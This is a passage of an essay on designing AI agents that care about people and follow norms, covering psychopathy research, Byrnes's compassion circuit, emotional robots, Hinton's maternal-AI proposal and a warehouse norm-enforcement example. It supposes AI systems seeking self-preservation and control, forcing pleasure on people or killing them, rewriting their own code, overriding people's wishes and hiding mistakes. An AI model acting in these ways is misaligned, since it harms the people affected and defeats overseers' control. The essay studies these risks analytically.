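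Their study is more than five times as large as Blair's and deserves more weight. But an offender could classify the acts correctly just by remembering which ones other people take more seriously, so a correct answer may not express the offender's own view. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that tried to separate people's own standards from their understanding of society's by asking some participants what they personally found acceptable and others what society would accept. Its results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ somewhat from other people in both.

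In *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, Sackris makes the more basic objection that moral judgement is not a separate kind of judgement. If he is right, the task can't detect whether somebody lacks it. But most participants in the debate accept that psychopaths know which acts other people forbid and punish, and that may be enough for the question of norms.

### Knowledge without motivation

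The patients injured as adults and the offenders in the larger study both suggest that a person can know a norm well and still not be moved by it. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* tested this more directly by giving 102 students a set of moral dilemmas and asking, for each one, whether an action was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, were more likely to say they would harm someone for a greater benefit, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The participants were students imagining what they would do, so the result is weak evidence about violent offenders or real behaviour.

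Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have at least some inclination to avoid it, and that a person without any is only repeating what others call wrong. On this view, a psychopath who felt no such inclination would not be a counterexample, because he would not be making a real moral judgement. The dispute is partly about what counts as a judgement. Either side could accept that someone can state a rule accurately, predict who will object to a violation, and commit it anyway. Language models can show a similar gap between what they say about a rule and what they do.

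It is less clear which missing feeling is responsible. The patients with prefrontal damage had trouble anticipating bad outcomes, including for themselves. People with psychopathy have weaker bodily responses to other people's distress, according to *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, though they perform normally on tests of self-control and of inferring what others think when those tests have no emotional content. Psychopathy is the closest human parallel to Yudkowsky's paperclip agent, which understands people without sympathising with them, but the parallel is imperfect because people with psychopathy are also worse at recognising sad and frightened faces. They may get less practice at noticing distress because they don't care about it.

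Autism provides a partial contrast. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what someone is thinking or feeling from a facial expression or a hint. They may fail to notice that a friend is upset, but be distressed and eager to help once they find out. When Blair gave autistic children a version of the task in 1996, they distinguished moral from conventional rules as other children do. This is only indirect evidence of concern, because a child could know that hitting is worse than breaking a convention without minding that somebody got hurt. Autistic people also vary a great deal, and people who aren't autistic often misread them too.

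Even so, the two conditions suggest that mind modelling and caring are at least partly separate in people, as Yudkowsky argued they could be in a machine. Conversely, a machine that cared could still do harm if it was bad at working out what people want.

### From human patients to machines

Even in small samples, a few clear cases are enough to show that someone can know a norm without following it, but they can't show that nobody can learn or follow norms without a particular feeling. One person who did so would disprove that claim, and such a person would have little reason to see a neurologist, so clinical studies could easily miss them.

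Another problem is that early brain damage alters development, so an affected child differs from other children in more than the damaged part. The rest of the brain grows differently, and parents and teachers may respond differently to a child who ignores punishment. Development can also make up for a loss. This is possibly why the voles that lacked oxytocin receptors from conception coped better than voles in earlier studies that were given drugs to block the hormone in adulthood. In people, by contrast, prefrontal damage seems to do more harm when it occurs earlier. Neither pattern lets an engineer predict what would happen to a machine that never had the part.

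Language models differ from the Iowa patients injured as babies, who knew too little about how to handle social situations, perhaps because they couldn't learn from punishment. A model can acquire this knowledge without fearing punishment, because it learns about norms from an enormous amount of text. The patients injured as adults are a more relevant warning, because they gave good answers in the laboratory but behaved badly outside it. A designer who only asks a machine what it ought to do could fail to predict how it will act, just as a doctor who only interviewed these patients could have missed their bad behavior.

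Finally, every person in these studies had a human brain, in which feelings play a large part in turning judgements into actions. When those feelings are weak, a person may have little other motive to keep a rule they would benefit from breaking. A machine might have another motive, since a designer might be able to make it pursue compliance with a norm as directly as a chess program pursues a win. The clinical cases give good reason not to assume that an agent that knows a norm will be motivated to follow it, but they can't show that the motive has to be a feeling.

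## Proposed designs for an agent that cares about others

Concern for others is one motive a designer might try to give a machine for following norms. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain and AI safety at the Astera Institute, has described a possible brain circuit for compassion in enough detail that an engineer could start to copy it. A team of roboticists, psychologists and neuroscientists wants robots to learn concern for others through emotions of their own. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants AI to have something like a mother's instincts, though he doesn't know how to produce them. Other writers have asked what good care should aim at. These proposals are still plans, so most of what follows is about whether each mechanism would do what its designers expect.

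### A circuit for compassion and spite

Byrnes starts by asking, in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), how genes can produce feelings that depend on what a person has learned. In his example, an acquaintance called Rita makes a remark about politics which implies that she thinks you are stupid, and it hurts. On his view, the hurt comes from circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that genes lay down before birth. These circuits work like a reward function, making pain bad, and food good when you are hungry. But your knowledge of Rita and of politics is in other parts of the brain, which learn from experience and store what they learn as unlabelled patterns of nerve activity. Genes can't specify in advance which of your neurons will come to represent Rita, so Byrnes has to explain how they make her remark hurt.

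An engineer has the same problem with a trained network. The idea that somebody is in pain may be encoded in its billions of numbers, but a reward function can't use it until something identifies it.

Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, suggests how the brain does this:

1. Inborn detectors respond to rough signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They switch on a signal that means "I am thinking of a person".
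2. A learning circuit picks up which thoughts usually accompany that signal. From then on, just thinking of a friend can switch it on.
3. While the signal is on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body. If an idea of some feeling is active at that moment, it probably concerns the other person.
4. Another learning circuit has found out from the brain's own experience which ideas go with pleasure and displeasure. It now converts the idea into a simple message that the inborn circuits can use, such as "this person seems unhappy".
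5. The inborn circuits turn the message into a reward or a punishment. Its sign depends on whether they have the other person down as a friend or an enemy, and its size depends on how important the encounter seems.

Byrnes illustrates the fourth step with a bullying boss called Zoe. One circuit learns that talking to Zoe is stressful for you, and a separate one responds when Zoe herself seems stressed, so the brain doesn't confuse her feelings with yours.

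We can write the last step roughly as

reward = friend-or-enemy setting × importance × how pleased the other seems

Suppose a close friend's misery counts as –4, the friend's importance to you is 1, and the setting for a friend is +1. You then receive a punishment of –4. For an acquaintance who matters half as much to you, the punishment is –2. For an enemy, the setting is –1, so the same misery gives you a reward of +4. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the circuit could explain why a loved one's suffering moves us much more than a stranger's, which puzzled Darwin.

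The first four steps only model other minds. Caring depends on the fifth, and the same design would produce spite if the sign of that step were reversed. So an engineer who taught a machine to read people's feelings perfectly would still have to decide how those feelings should affect it.

The circuit often fires when the other person is also thinking about you, because people attract your attention by catching your eye or saying "hey". In such cases, what you find rewarding is that they feel good about *you*. Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, therefore divides the circuit's output into four streams:

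| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy and not to suffer | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight with them |

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) says he would leave the two enemy streams out of an AI. Sympathy Reward corresponds to caring, while Approval Reward has more to do with following norms.

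The evidence for the circuit is thin. Byrnes is confident about the inborn detectors and the learning circuits but calls his examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". Experiments have found that rats free a trapped companion only if they are on friendly terms with it, as the friend-or-enemy setting would predict, but he acknowledges that rats might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He suggests that neuroscientists could look for the "thinking of a person" signal by finding the brain's face detector and studying the cells it connects to. He expects much less from psychological experiments because he thinks he could explain almost any result they produced, which also means they can't provide much support for the theory. This might not matter to an engineer, since the design could work in a machine even if human brains work differently.

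### Why the thought of suffering has to hurt

Sympathy Reward has to respond to thoughts as well as sights, and Byrnes explains why with the example of a spider. If your brain punished you only when you could see the spider, you could close your eyes to feel better, and you would soon learn not to worry about spiders you can't see. To keep you wary of a spider behind you, your brain has to punish you when you merely believe it is there. Similarly, an agent punished only by the sight of a suffering friend would help a friend in the same room and forget one in a hospital across town.

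This makes the step from imitating feelings to sharing them look harder than Yudkowsky suggests. If Byrnes is right about learning, a brain that winces at a friend's injury will gradually learn that the injury does it no harm and stop wincing, unless something keeps punishing it when the friend is hurt. An AI that uses the same parts of its network to represent its own setbacks and other people's might likewise lose any sympathy this overlap gave it at first.

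An agent trained in this way can care about its friend, rather than help only to get the reward. Byrnes would distinguish the reward, which is a signal that trains the agent, from the desire, which is what the agent ends up wanting. A person who has learned to want a friend to recover wants the recovery itself, and probably knows nothing about the hypothalamus. This meets the definition of caring used here, because the friend's welfare has become an end in itself. However, Byrnes adds that such desires last only as long as rewards keep confirming them.

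A painful thought also gives the agent a reason to stop thinking it. Byrnes lists five ways in which people avoid sympathy:

- They pay no attention to the person who is suffering.
- They pay attention without seeing a person, for example by looking at a deformity and not at the face.
- They come to regard the sufferer as an enemy.
- They decide that the sufferer is unimportant.
- They persuade themselves that the sufferer is really doing fine.

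Each of these relieves the observer without helping the sufferer. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever *do* attend to a friend in distress. He attributes this to other motives: they like to think of themselves as compassionate because others would admire it, anxiety draws their attention back, and they love their friends or just want to be with people. An engineer who copied Sympathy Reward alone would therefore leave out much of what makes it useful. A machine might also be better than people at ignoring suffering, if it could filter its own camera feed or delete a memory.

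Even when sympathy holds an agent's attention, it can mislead the agent. The agent may help the person in front of it in a way that harms someone else, or relieve discomfort now but cause worse discomfort later. It may give people what it would want in their situation, not what they want. Anyone who knows that it responds to distress can manipulate it by pretending to be upset.

### Pleasure by force

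The most serious problem with Sympathy Reward is that it responds to how people feel rather than what they want. A woman relearning to walk after a stroke may be tired and frustrated but determined to go on. An agent that responds only to her frustration has a reason to carry her everywhere, or to sedate her. Byrnes's own examples include slipping antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks and forcing people into machines that give them pleasant illusions. This would horrify most people, and he thinks that is largely because Approval Reward usually outweighs Sympathy Reward.

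A powerful AI with Sympathy Reward and nothing to oppose it could go much further. Byrnes imagines it "strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips", or killing everyone and filling the universe with whatever substance feels the most pleasure. This would end nearly everything people value, though he doesn't think it would be the worst possible future.

Byrnes sets out an argument that a designer might be able to solve the problem by turning the sympathy down. If Sympathy Reward is extremely strong, the AI forces pleasure on people, and if it is extremely weak, it has no effect, so some range of strengths in between should do some good without overwhelming the AI's other motives. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows where the range is. The range may not exist, because any strength that is enough to make the AI helpful might also make it somewhat inclined to override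 people. A setting that worked in a test might also fail once the AI had more opportunities to override them.

Byrnes has a future kind of AI in mind, one that learns from rewards throughout its life as a brain does, and not today's language models. To give such an AI sympathy, engineers would need to do three things:

1. They have to give the reward function access to the AI's concepts of human emotions. The AI might have similar emotions itself, or engineers might let it watch a great many videos of people and then search its network for the concepts and label them. Byrnes leans towards the second method but sees unsolved problems with it. One difficulty is that a label which fits a concept today may not fit it after the network has learned more.
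2. They have to make sure the AI uses these concepts when it deals with people. Software that detects faces and speech could prompt it to do so, and a reward for paying attention to people would help to stop it from looking away.
3. They have to connect the AI's beliefs about people's feelings to rewards and punishments, in roughly the way the brain circuit is supposed to do.

The second step also determines whom the AI will care about, since a detector that responds to human faces may miss everyone else.

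### Robots with emotions of their own

In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) propose giving robots bodies with needs so that the robots could have emotions of their own. They reject lists of rules like the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human. To obey that law, a robot would have to understand it fully, perceive every situation correctly and foresee all the consequences of its actions.

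Their robot starts with simulated hormones and with internal quantities that it has to keep within limits, much as an animal has to keep its temperature within limits. Some events are therefore good or bad for the robot itself. It feels "hope" when it expects something good and "fear" when it expects something bad. If the good thing fails to happen it feels frustration, and if the bad thing fails to happen it feels relief. The rule is

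value of the new emotion = value of what happened – value of what the robot expected

If the robot expects a scolding worth –5 and nothing happens, the outcome minus the expectation is 0 – (–5) = 5, which is relief. If it expects praise worth 5 and gets none, the difference is –5, which is frustration. Balkenius and colleagues treat shame as fear of a social punishment and pride as hope of a social reward, so the robot needs no separate mechanism for them.

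The robot learns about right and wrong partly by watching others. Suppose it sees one agent hit another. It hears a cry and sees a pained face, and perhaps a flinch or widening pupils. It works out from the timing of the movements that the blow caused the pain. It then lowers the value it gives to hitting, as if it had struck the blow itself and got a bad result. It also comes to expect more violence from the attacker. Ideally it feels anger or compassion, and reproaches the attacker or gets in the way.

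To do all this, the robot needs more than emotions. Balkenius and colleagues think it should grow up among people, as a child does but faster, and adopt some of their values. It must remember what its actions lead to, so that when it wants a result, it can look for an action that will produce it. It must also infer what others are trying to do. For example, if someone keeps moving towards an object, the robot can guess that they want it and that blocking the way would hinder them.

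The learning could easily go wrong. The robot might conclude that there is something bad about the victim for getting hit. It might mistake a playful punch for an attack. It might even learn to hit people. Balkenius and colleagues cite a 1961 experiment in which young children who had watched an adult attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves.

Having feelings also doesn't make an agent care about anyone else's. The robot's needs give it a reason to avoid being hit, but no reason to mind when somebody else is hit. The designers supply that reason by making another agent's cry lower the value of the action that caused it. They could as easily have made the cry raise the value, which would have produced a robot that enjoys cruelty. The body gives the robot some experience of harm with which to interpret other people's pain, as in the fourth step of Byrnes's circuit. A language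 model gets its information about pain from text, which may be enough for recognising distress.

Giving a robot needs also has a drawback. The robot then has its own welfare to protect, so it has a reason to put its needs first when they conflict with a person's.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

In August 2025, Hinton told an AI conference in Las Vegas that intelligent AI agents would soon acquire two goals nobody had given them, staying alive and getting more control (Fortune, 2025). Both goals are useful for almost any task, since an agent that has been switched off can't finish its work. Hinton thought such agents would be too clever for people to dominate. He knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby", so he wanted developers to give AI maternal instincts. He said that an AI that wasn't going to parent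 him would replace him, according to Futurism's *Mommy Issues*.

Hinton has since kept to this idea but explained it in different ways. In June 2026, *Hinton吹哨了* (听雨, 2026) summarised an interview in which he was less concerned with how to restrain a superintelligence than with why it would want to treat people well. In September he described an AI whose task is to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that a moderately intelligent AI might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in. But he said that today's systems care mainly about achieving whatever goal they are given, and that people might be safer if the systems' main concern were human well-being.

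By October, Hinton was warning that humanity would be finished if a superintelligence ever cared more about itself than about protecting people. He said this in a clip covered by 新浪网's *图灵奖和诺奖双料得主辛顿绝望改口* (2026). On 20 October he spoke at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) compares today's AI to a tiger cub that may eat its owners when it grows up, and contrasts an obedient assistant with a mother programmed to look after a helpless baby.

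At the same festival he questioned whether developers could make a protective drive last in a system that can rewrite its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). There is a fairly good reply to this doubt. A loving mother would refuse a pill that would stop her caring about her child, because she can see that the child would suffer. An AI that really cared about people would have the same reason not to change the code that makes it care.

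The reply works only if the AI cares about people and not about its own discomfort. Byrnes's account of looking away suggests how it could fail, since an agent that finds other people's suffering painful could rewrite itself to stop feeling that pain. An exhausted, desperate mother might also be tempted to take the pill. An AI could also damage the drive by accident while improving something else, or its owner could remove the drive. Hinton's doubt is therefore reasonable, though it applies to any motive designers might give a self-modifying machine, including obedience.

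### The case against maternal AI

The most obvious objection to Hinton's proposal is that he describes a result but no method for achieving it. He said in 2025 that he did not know how to do it technically and urged researchers to work on it, Entrepreneur reported. A method would have to contain something like Byrnes's three steps, which are still a sketch.

TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports that Hinton's call started an argument among cognitive scientists over whether AI is a new kind of being or a tool for making predictions. If it is only a tool, it may be misleading to say it has instincts. But a tool can still pursue a goal, and a system that reliably protected people would benefit them even if it felt nothing, so the argument matters more to whether the system would be caring than to whether it would be safe.

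The comparison with mothers has weaknesses. A baby can get its mother out of bed by crying, but she decides where they live, what the baby eats and when it sleeps. Hinton seems to accept that something similar could happen with AI. Ma reports him as saying that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people, because that is how to get things done. A mother also favours her own child over other people's, so an AI with maternal feelings towards its owner might be dangerous to everyone else. Finally, most children grow up, but people whom an AI looked after might stay dependent on it for life.

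Byrnes's warning about forced pleasure also applies to the maternal AI if its instincts respond mainly to how those in its care feel. A good mother tolerates some of her child's tears, for instance when the child is learning to ride a bicycle, but she may not be able to judge by instinct alone which tears to tolerate.

### Care that builds the other's agency

*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) summarises an answer to this from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's work. She holds that good carers help the other person become able to choose and act independently, rather than aiming at an outcome fixed in advance. On this view, an agent caring for the woman who had a stroke should measure its success by how much she can do for herself, and it should sometimes let her struggle.

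Brian Christian, who writes about AI, applies the idea to how engineers train these systems. They first programmed behaviour by hand, then designed rewards, then had machines learn from demonstrations, and then from people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Christian thinks this increasingly resembles raising a child, since the aim is an agent that can act independently in a changing world. He also expects the roles to reverse once AI becomes more capable than people, and then it will matter what machines have learned about care. A machine that has learned only to satisfy preferences might spoil people until they can do little for themselves. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this danger "enfeeblement" and compares such people to passengers on a cruise ship run by machines.

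Christian points out that carers often go against what someone wants at the moment for the sake of what is good for them, as when a parent refuses a child more sweets. This is a risky model for a powerful machine. An AI that overrides an adult's wishes for her own good may be doing what Byrnes fears. Gopnik's standard helps limit this, because drugging someone into contentment doesn't make her more able to run her life. It gives less guidance when a person freely chooses something that will leave her less independent, such as moving into a care home.

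B. Scot Rousse, a philosopher, is more concerned with what AI does to people's own capacity to care. He distinguishes systems that *cater*, by giving people what they ask for, from systems that support care, which he regards as a set of skills that people lose if they don't practise them:

- **Receptivity** is being open to things that turn out to matter. A dating app that offers only matches chosen in advance leaves little room for it.
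- **Articulation** is turning a vague sense that something is wrong into words that others can act on. An AI that writes all your arguments for you takes away the practice.
- **Commitment under uncertainty** is staking yourself on a person or project without a guarantee. A system that always recommends the "best" option discourages this.
- **Coordination** is asking, promising and putting things right with other people. Software agents that arrange everything between them leave people with less of this to do.

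Rousse's standard is easier to apply than Hinton's, since researchers could check whether people who use a system get better or worse at these things. But by "care" he means that something matters to a person, which he says is morally neutral, since a drug cartel cares about its business. Good care also has to respect other people's autonomy and answer to their claims. His proposal also doesn't require a machine to care about anyone. A tutoring program could pass all his tests without any concern for its pupils, as long as its designers had built it to develop the pupils' abilities.

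That may be good enough for a tutor, whose makers can correct it if it starts to do harm. Caring would matter more in a machine that nobody could correct, because its treatment of people would depend on what it wanted. The table combines the proposals into a list of parts such a machine would need.

| Part | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A way to recognise that another being has feelings | The agent treats a person like furniture |
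| A way to tell how the other is faring | It misses distress, or gives others what it would like itself |
| A motive that makes the other's good count as good | It understands people without concern, or enjoys their suffering |
| A response to the thought of suffering as well as the sight | It forgets anyone who is out of view |
| A reason to keep paying attention | It looks away, or decides that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant or fine |
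| Knowledge of causes and later effects | It blames the wrong party, or brings relief now and harm later |
| Respect for what others want and can do for themselves | It forces pleasure on people, or leaves them helpless |
| A balance with its other motives | Self-protection or its assigned task wins whenever they conflict with someone's welfare |
| Protection against changes to its code | The caring disappears through an accident, an owner's decision or the agent's own wish for relief |

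## Proposed designs for an agent that follows norms and punishes violations

An agent with every part in that table would look after people, but it might still jump a queue, or watch others do so without minding. Many norms protect nobody in particular. A rule about which shelf returned goods go on is useful only if nearly everyone follows it, and an agent can't discover the rule just by caring about people. It also needs a way to learn what the group expects, a reason to comply, and a reason to respond when others don't comply.

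### Learning norms and acting on them

*A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (Sripada and Stich, 2012) proposes that people are born with two mechanisms for following norms and punishing violations. The *acquisition mechanism* detects signs that the local group has a norm, infers what the norm is, and passes it to the *implementation mechanism*. The implementation mechanism stores the norm in a kind of database, detects violations, and produces motives to comply and to punish violators. The acquisition mechanism starts early in childhood and runs automatically, so people can't decide to stop picking up the norms around them, though it may gradually shut down after adolescence.

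The norms in the database come from outside the agent. Most societies have norms about violence, for example, but the Semai of Malaysia forbid even insults, while the Yanomamö of South America admire displays of fighting spirit. A machine built on this model would have something that functions as norms wherever it went, but it would hold human norms only if it learned them from humans.

Sripada and Stich use "a motive to comply" to mean wanting to follow a rule for its own sake. For example, people leave tips in roadside restaurants that they will never visit again, and take their litter home from empty beaches. The motive to punish also seems to develop without being taught. Children who have learned that it is wrong to hit babies get angry with a person who does, although adults seldom tell them that they should. *Supplement to The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Kelly, Westra and Setman,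 2025) describes a diagram of the model that has separate boxes for the two motives. A designer could presumably build either one alone, and an agent with only the motive to comply would follow the rules but not punish others for breaking them.

Sripada and Stich call the model a first pass, and researchers dispute most of it. Heyes (2023) doubts that people inherit machinery specifically for norms and gives general learning a larger role. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* questions whether there is a single norm system. According to *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020), researchers also disagree about whether the mind stores norms as sentences, as a record of what brings rewards in which situations, or in some other form.

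If norms need special machinery, engineers have to build it, but if general learning is enough, a good learner might pick norms up from exposure. Language models learned many norms from text, which is some evidence that general learning is enough, at least for acquiring norms.

Nobody is sure which signs people use to recognise a norm. Seeing someone punished can't be the only one, since children learn some norms before they have seen anybody break them. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle describes two ways a robot might learn norms. It could observe what people usually do and how they react to exceptions, treating a strong reaction as a sign of a strict rule and a mild one as a sign of a convenience. Or people could simply tell it the rules. As a substitute for years of family life, Malle suggested showing robots films and television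 from around the world, with people helping to label what happens. These show murder far more often than routine work such as stocktaking, so a robot taught this way would learn rather little about such work.

### A damaged part in a warehouse

Suppose a robot works in a warehouse that supplies brake parts to garages. It sees a human colleague, Tom, drop a brake disc, look at it, and slide it behind a pallet.

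The robot first has to notice that something is out of the ordinary, which is hard because people in a warehouse constantly put things down in odd places. Then it has to find the relevant norm. A supervisor may have told it that damaged stock goes on a marked shelf with a red tag, or it may have worked this out after seeing the supervisor shout at someone who had put a cracked disc back in its box.

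How the robot stores the norm may affect its judgments. Sripada and Stich suggest that people may remember typical cases rather than general rules, and judge a new act by its similarity to whichever cases come to mind. A robot that did the same might compare Tom with a worker who stole stock, or with one who put a part aside to deal with after lunch. If recent events determined which case it recalled, the robot could judge the same act differently on different days.

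Next, the robot has to decide what Tom meant to do. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz describe a woman who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About three quarters of people think she did it on purpose. Learning that she was homeless and needed a shirt supports that reading, while learning that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room suggests it was an accident. Tom might be hiding the disc, or keeping it out of the way until he can find a tag.

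He might also be new and not know the rule. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, writes the condition for knowingly breaking a norm as

does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬may(x, a))

which means that agent x does a and knows that a is not allowed. Sifakis devised this for artificial agents whose stored knowledge an inspector can read. The robot can't read Tom's mind, so it has to work with probabilities.

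Some invented numbers show what difference this makes. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Tom meant to conceal the damage. Catching someone who did is worth 5 to the firm, and accusing someone who didn't does 20 worth of harm. If p is the chance that Tom is guilty, the robot should accuse him only if

p × 5 > (1 − p) × 20

or p is above 0.8. So it shouldn't accuse him yet. But it can report the disc without accusing anyone. If a cracked disc does 50 worth of harm when it reaches a customer, and a needless inspection wastes only 1, the robot should report the disc once it sees more than about a 2 per cent chance that the disc is cracked.

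The robot could also ask Tom about the disc, to learn more about his intent and give him a chance to put things right. Suppose nine out of ten innocent workers would then fetch a red tag, and half of the guilty ones would too, out of embarrassment. If Tom fetches a tag, the chance that he meant to hide the disc falls to 56 per cent. If he doesn't, it rises to 92 per cent, and the robot has good grounds for telling the supervisor what it saw.

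If Tom does put things right, the robot should probably let the matter drop. A designer may not want to copy people too closely here. Sripada and Stich describe a study in which people watched films of someone doing wrong and chose among different endings. They preferred the wrongdoer to suffer, to know why he was suffering, and to be humiliated in public, and they rejected an ending in which he felt real remorse and became a better person. A robot with the same preferences would still want Tom to suffer after he had tagged the disc. A firm would be better off with a robot that remembered the incident and took it further only if it happened again.

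### Who may criticise whom

The robot needs words like "damaged", "hidden" and "supposed to" to ask Tom about the disc. Malle and Scheutz list five components of moral competence: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral judgement and feeling, moral decision and action, and moral communication. The first, third and fourth overlap with Sripada and Stich's model. Malle and Scheutz add vocabulary and communication, which matter because people enforce most norms by talking. A machine could have some components without the others, so it might judge Tom correctly and still be bad at deciding what to do about it.

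Malle and Scheutz think a robot could judge well without feeling anything. Sripada and Stich think anger produces the human motive to punish, and cite a study in which a drug that blocks dopamine receptors reduced both people's anger and their willingness to punish unfairness. These views are compatible, because an agent can judge an act without wanting to punish it. But Malle and Scheutz expect a robot without feelings to have trouble expressing blame. Something seems wrong with a person who coolly remarks that a man deserves significant blame for hitting a child in the face. A robot may therefore need to match the strength of its words to the seriousness of the offence, even if it feels no outrage.

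Tom may also resent criticism from a machine. Malle and Scheutz expect people to treat robots as low in status, and low-status members can't always criticise others freely. Malle and Scheutz would have a robot hold back unless something like safety is at stake, as it is with a cracked brake disc but not an untidy shelf. They would also have the robot earn a team's trust before it enforces the team's norms.

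What the robot may say also depends on its relationship to Tom. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) argues that people judge behaviour by the role each partner occupies. It distinguishes four functions that a relationship can serve: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. In one example, a user tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed, and it replies that they will have to change the subject. This would be a bad failure in a mental health app but might be reasonable in a maths tutor. Similarly, a reprimand from the robot would be impertinent if it were Tom's assistant and took orders from him, but would be part of its job if the firm had made it a safety inspector.

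Some human role norms fit an AI partner better than others. Norms of hierarchy seem to transfer fairly easily, at least when the AI takes the orders. Norms about returning favours are harder to transfer. Tom covers for a tired workmate partly because he will be tired one day too, but the robot never tires and probably has no experiences, so he doesn't owe it a rest. Friendship is harder still, because friends are supposed to care about each other, and a user can hardly look after a chatbot that has no welfare. Earp and colleagues also point out that the AI's provider is a third party to the relationship. A user may confide in a chatbot as a friend, but the company sets the terms of that relationship.

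If people can't switch off the mechanism that picks up norms, as Sripada and Stich believe, they may respond to a machine's disapproval much as they would to a person's, even when they know it comes from a product. A lonely user may feel ashamed when a chatbot changes the subject. A company could exploit this by making its chatbot sound hurt so that customers feel bad about leaving. Good norms for an AI partner therefore have to restrict the provider as well as the machine.

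### Approval Reward and the first punishment

Byrnes suggests that people want to follow norms because of Approval Reward, one of the four streams in his proposed brain circuit. It makes it pleasant when people you like or admire think well of you and painful when they don't. Like Sympathy Reward, it responds to thoughts, so you can get a little of it by imagining how you would look to them. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day. Approval Reward could explain why someone takes litter home from an empty beach.

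People therefore follow the norms of those they admire. For example, thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. Byrnes extends the idea to punishment. If your friends admire honesty, you can get them to associate you with it by telling the truth or by criticising a liar. Similarly, someone whose friends like baggy jeans can feel a bit of pride when he mocks a stranger for wearing tight ones. Approval Reward could thus support almost any norm, as punishment does in Boyd and Richerson's model.

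A reader of Byrnes's work objected that this can keep punishment going but can't start it. Criticising a liar can show others that you value honesty, but only if they already know that people who value honesty criticise liars. If nobody had ever punished anyone, a person would expect no approval for doing so and would have no reason to start. Sympathy for victims might lead people to punish harmful acts, but it wouldn't explain why they also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

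Byrnes replied with an account in two steps:

1. People first punish for reasons that have nothing to do with norms. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents have to choose one. By arguing for sushi, Beth makes Alice's evening worse. Alice's brain moves Beth some way from "friend" towards "enemy", and Alice gets angry and lashes out.
2. Everyone notices that people get angry at those who do things they think bad, so anger comes to show what a person values. Now suppose Carol admires Doris, who prizes honesty. If Carol gets angry at a liar, Doris will conclude that Carol prizes honesty too, and Carol finds this rewarding.

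The reader thought this plausible but wanted to know how the brain comes to treat a friend as an enemy, which Byrnes has not worked out. The account fits Fehr and Fischbacher's finding that victims punish much harder than bystanders. If punishment began as retaliation for harm to one's own interests, we would expect victims to feel a stronger urge to punish. Other theories predict the same difference, so the finding is only modest support for the account.

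The reply complicates Byrnes's plan to leave the two enemy streams out of an AI. He already worries that omitting a major human emotion might impair the rest of the circuit, and those streams also start punishment in the first step. An AI without them could still learn to punish from people, who already do it. It could also act against bullies because it felt for their victims, and Byrnes thinks this would be enough. A population of only such machines would probably protect victims but have little urge to enforce harmless conventions. Few people would mind if fashion went unenforced, but some harmless-looking rules, such as which side of an aisle to drive on, prevent collisions.

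A worse drawback of Approval Reward is that a robot afraid of disapproval would have a motive to hide the discs it dropped. Tom may well have hidden the disc because he feared blame, and Byrnes himself attributes a good deal of lying, flattery and feigned ignorance to the same wish for approval that makes people helpful. The robot might also be slow to report anyone whose good opinion it valued, including the manager.

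### Whether a punisher must be punishable

An agent that can punish others should arguably be punishable too. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, reporting worked better once false reports lowered an agent's score. People also tend to resent criticism from someone who never has to answer for their own mistakes.

But speed cameras get drivers fined even though nobody can punish a camera. Most drivers accept this because a technician can recalibrate the camera, a court can cancel the fine, and a public authority is responsible for the camera. These safeguards are harder to arrange for a machine that makes its own judgements. The philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers gave fair warning that it might choose wrong targets, and the commander didn't order the attack. The machine can't suffer in a way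 that would count as punishment. Sparrow concludes that nobody can properly be blamed, and that using such weapons is therefore unjust.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that the robot itself could take the blame if it had "machine guilt". Roughly, the argument is that no fixed program can handle everything people do, so a robot that works among people has to learn from its mistakes, and people point out many mistakes by blaming someone. A useful robot must therefore be able to respond to blame. Machine guilt has three parts:

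- a way of registering that it did something wrong
- a way of registering how serious the wrong was
- a mechanism by which these change how the robot evaluates similar actions in future

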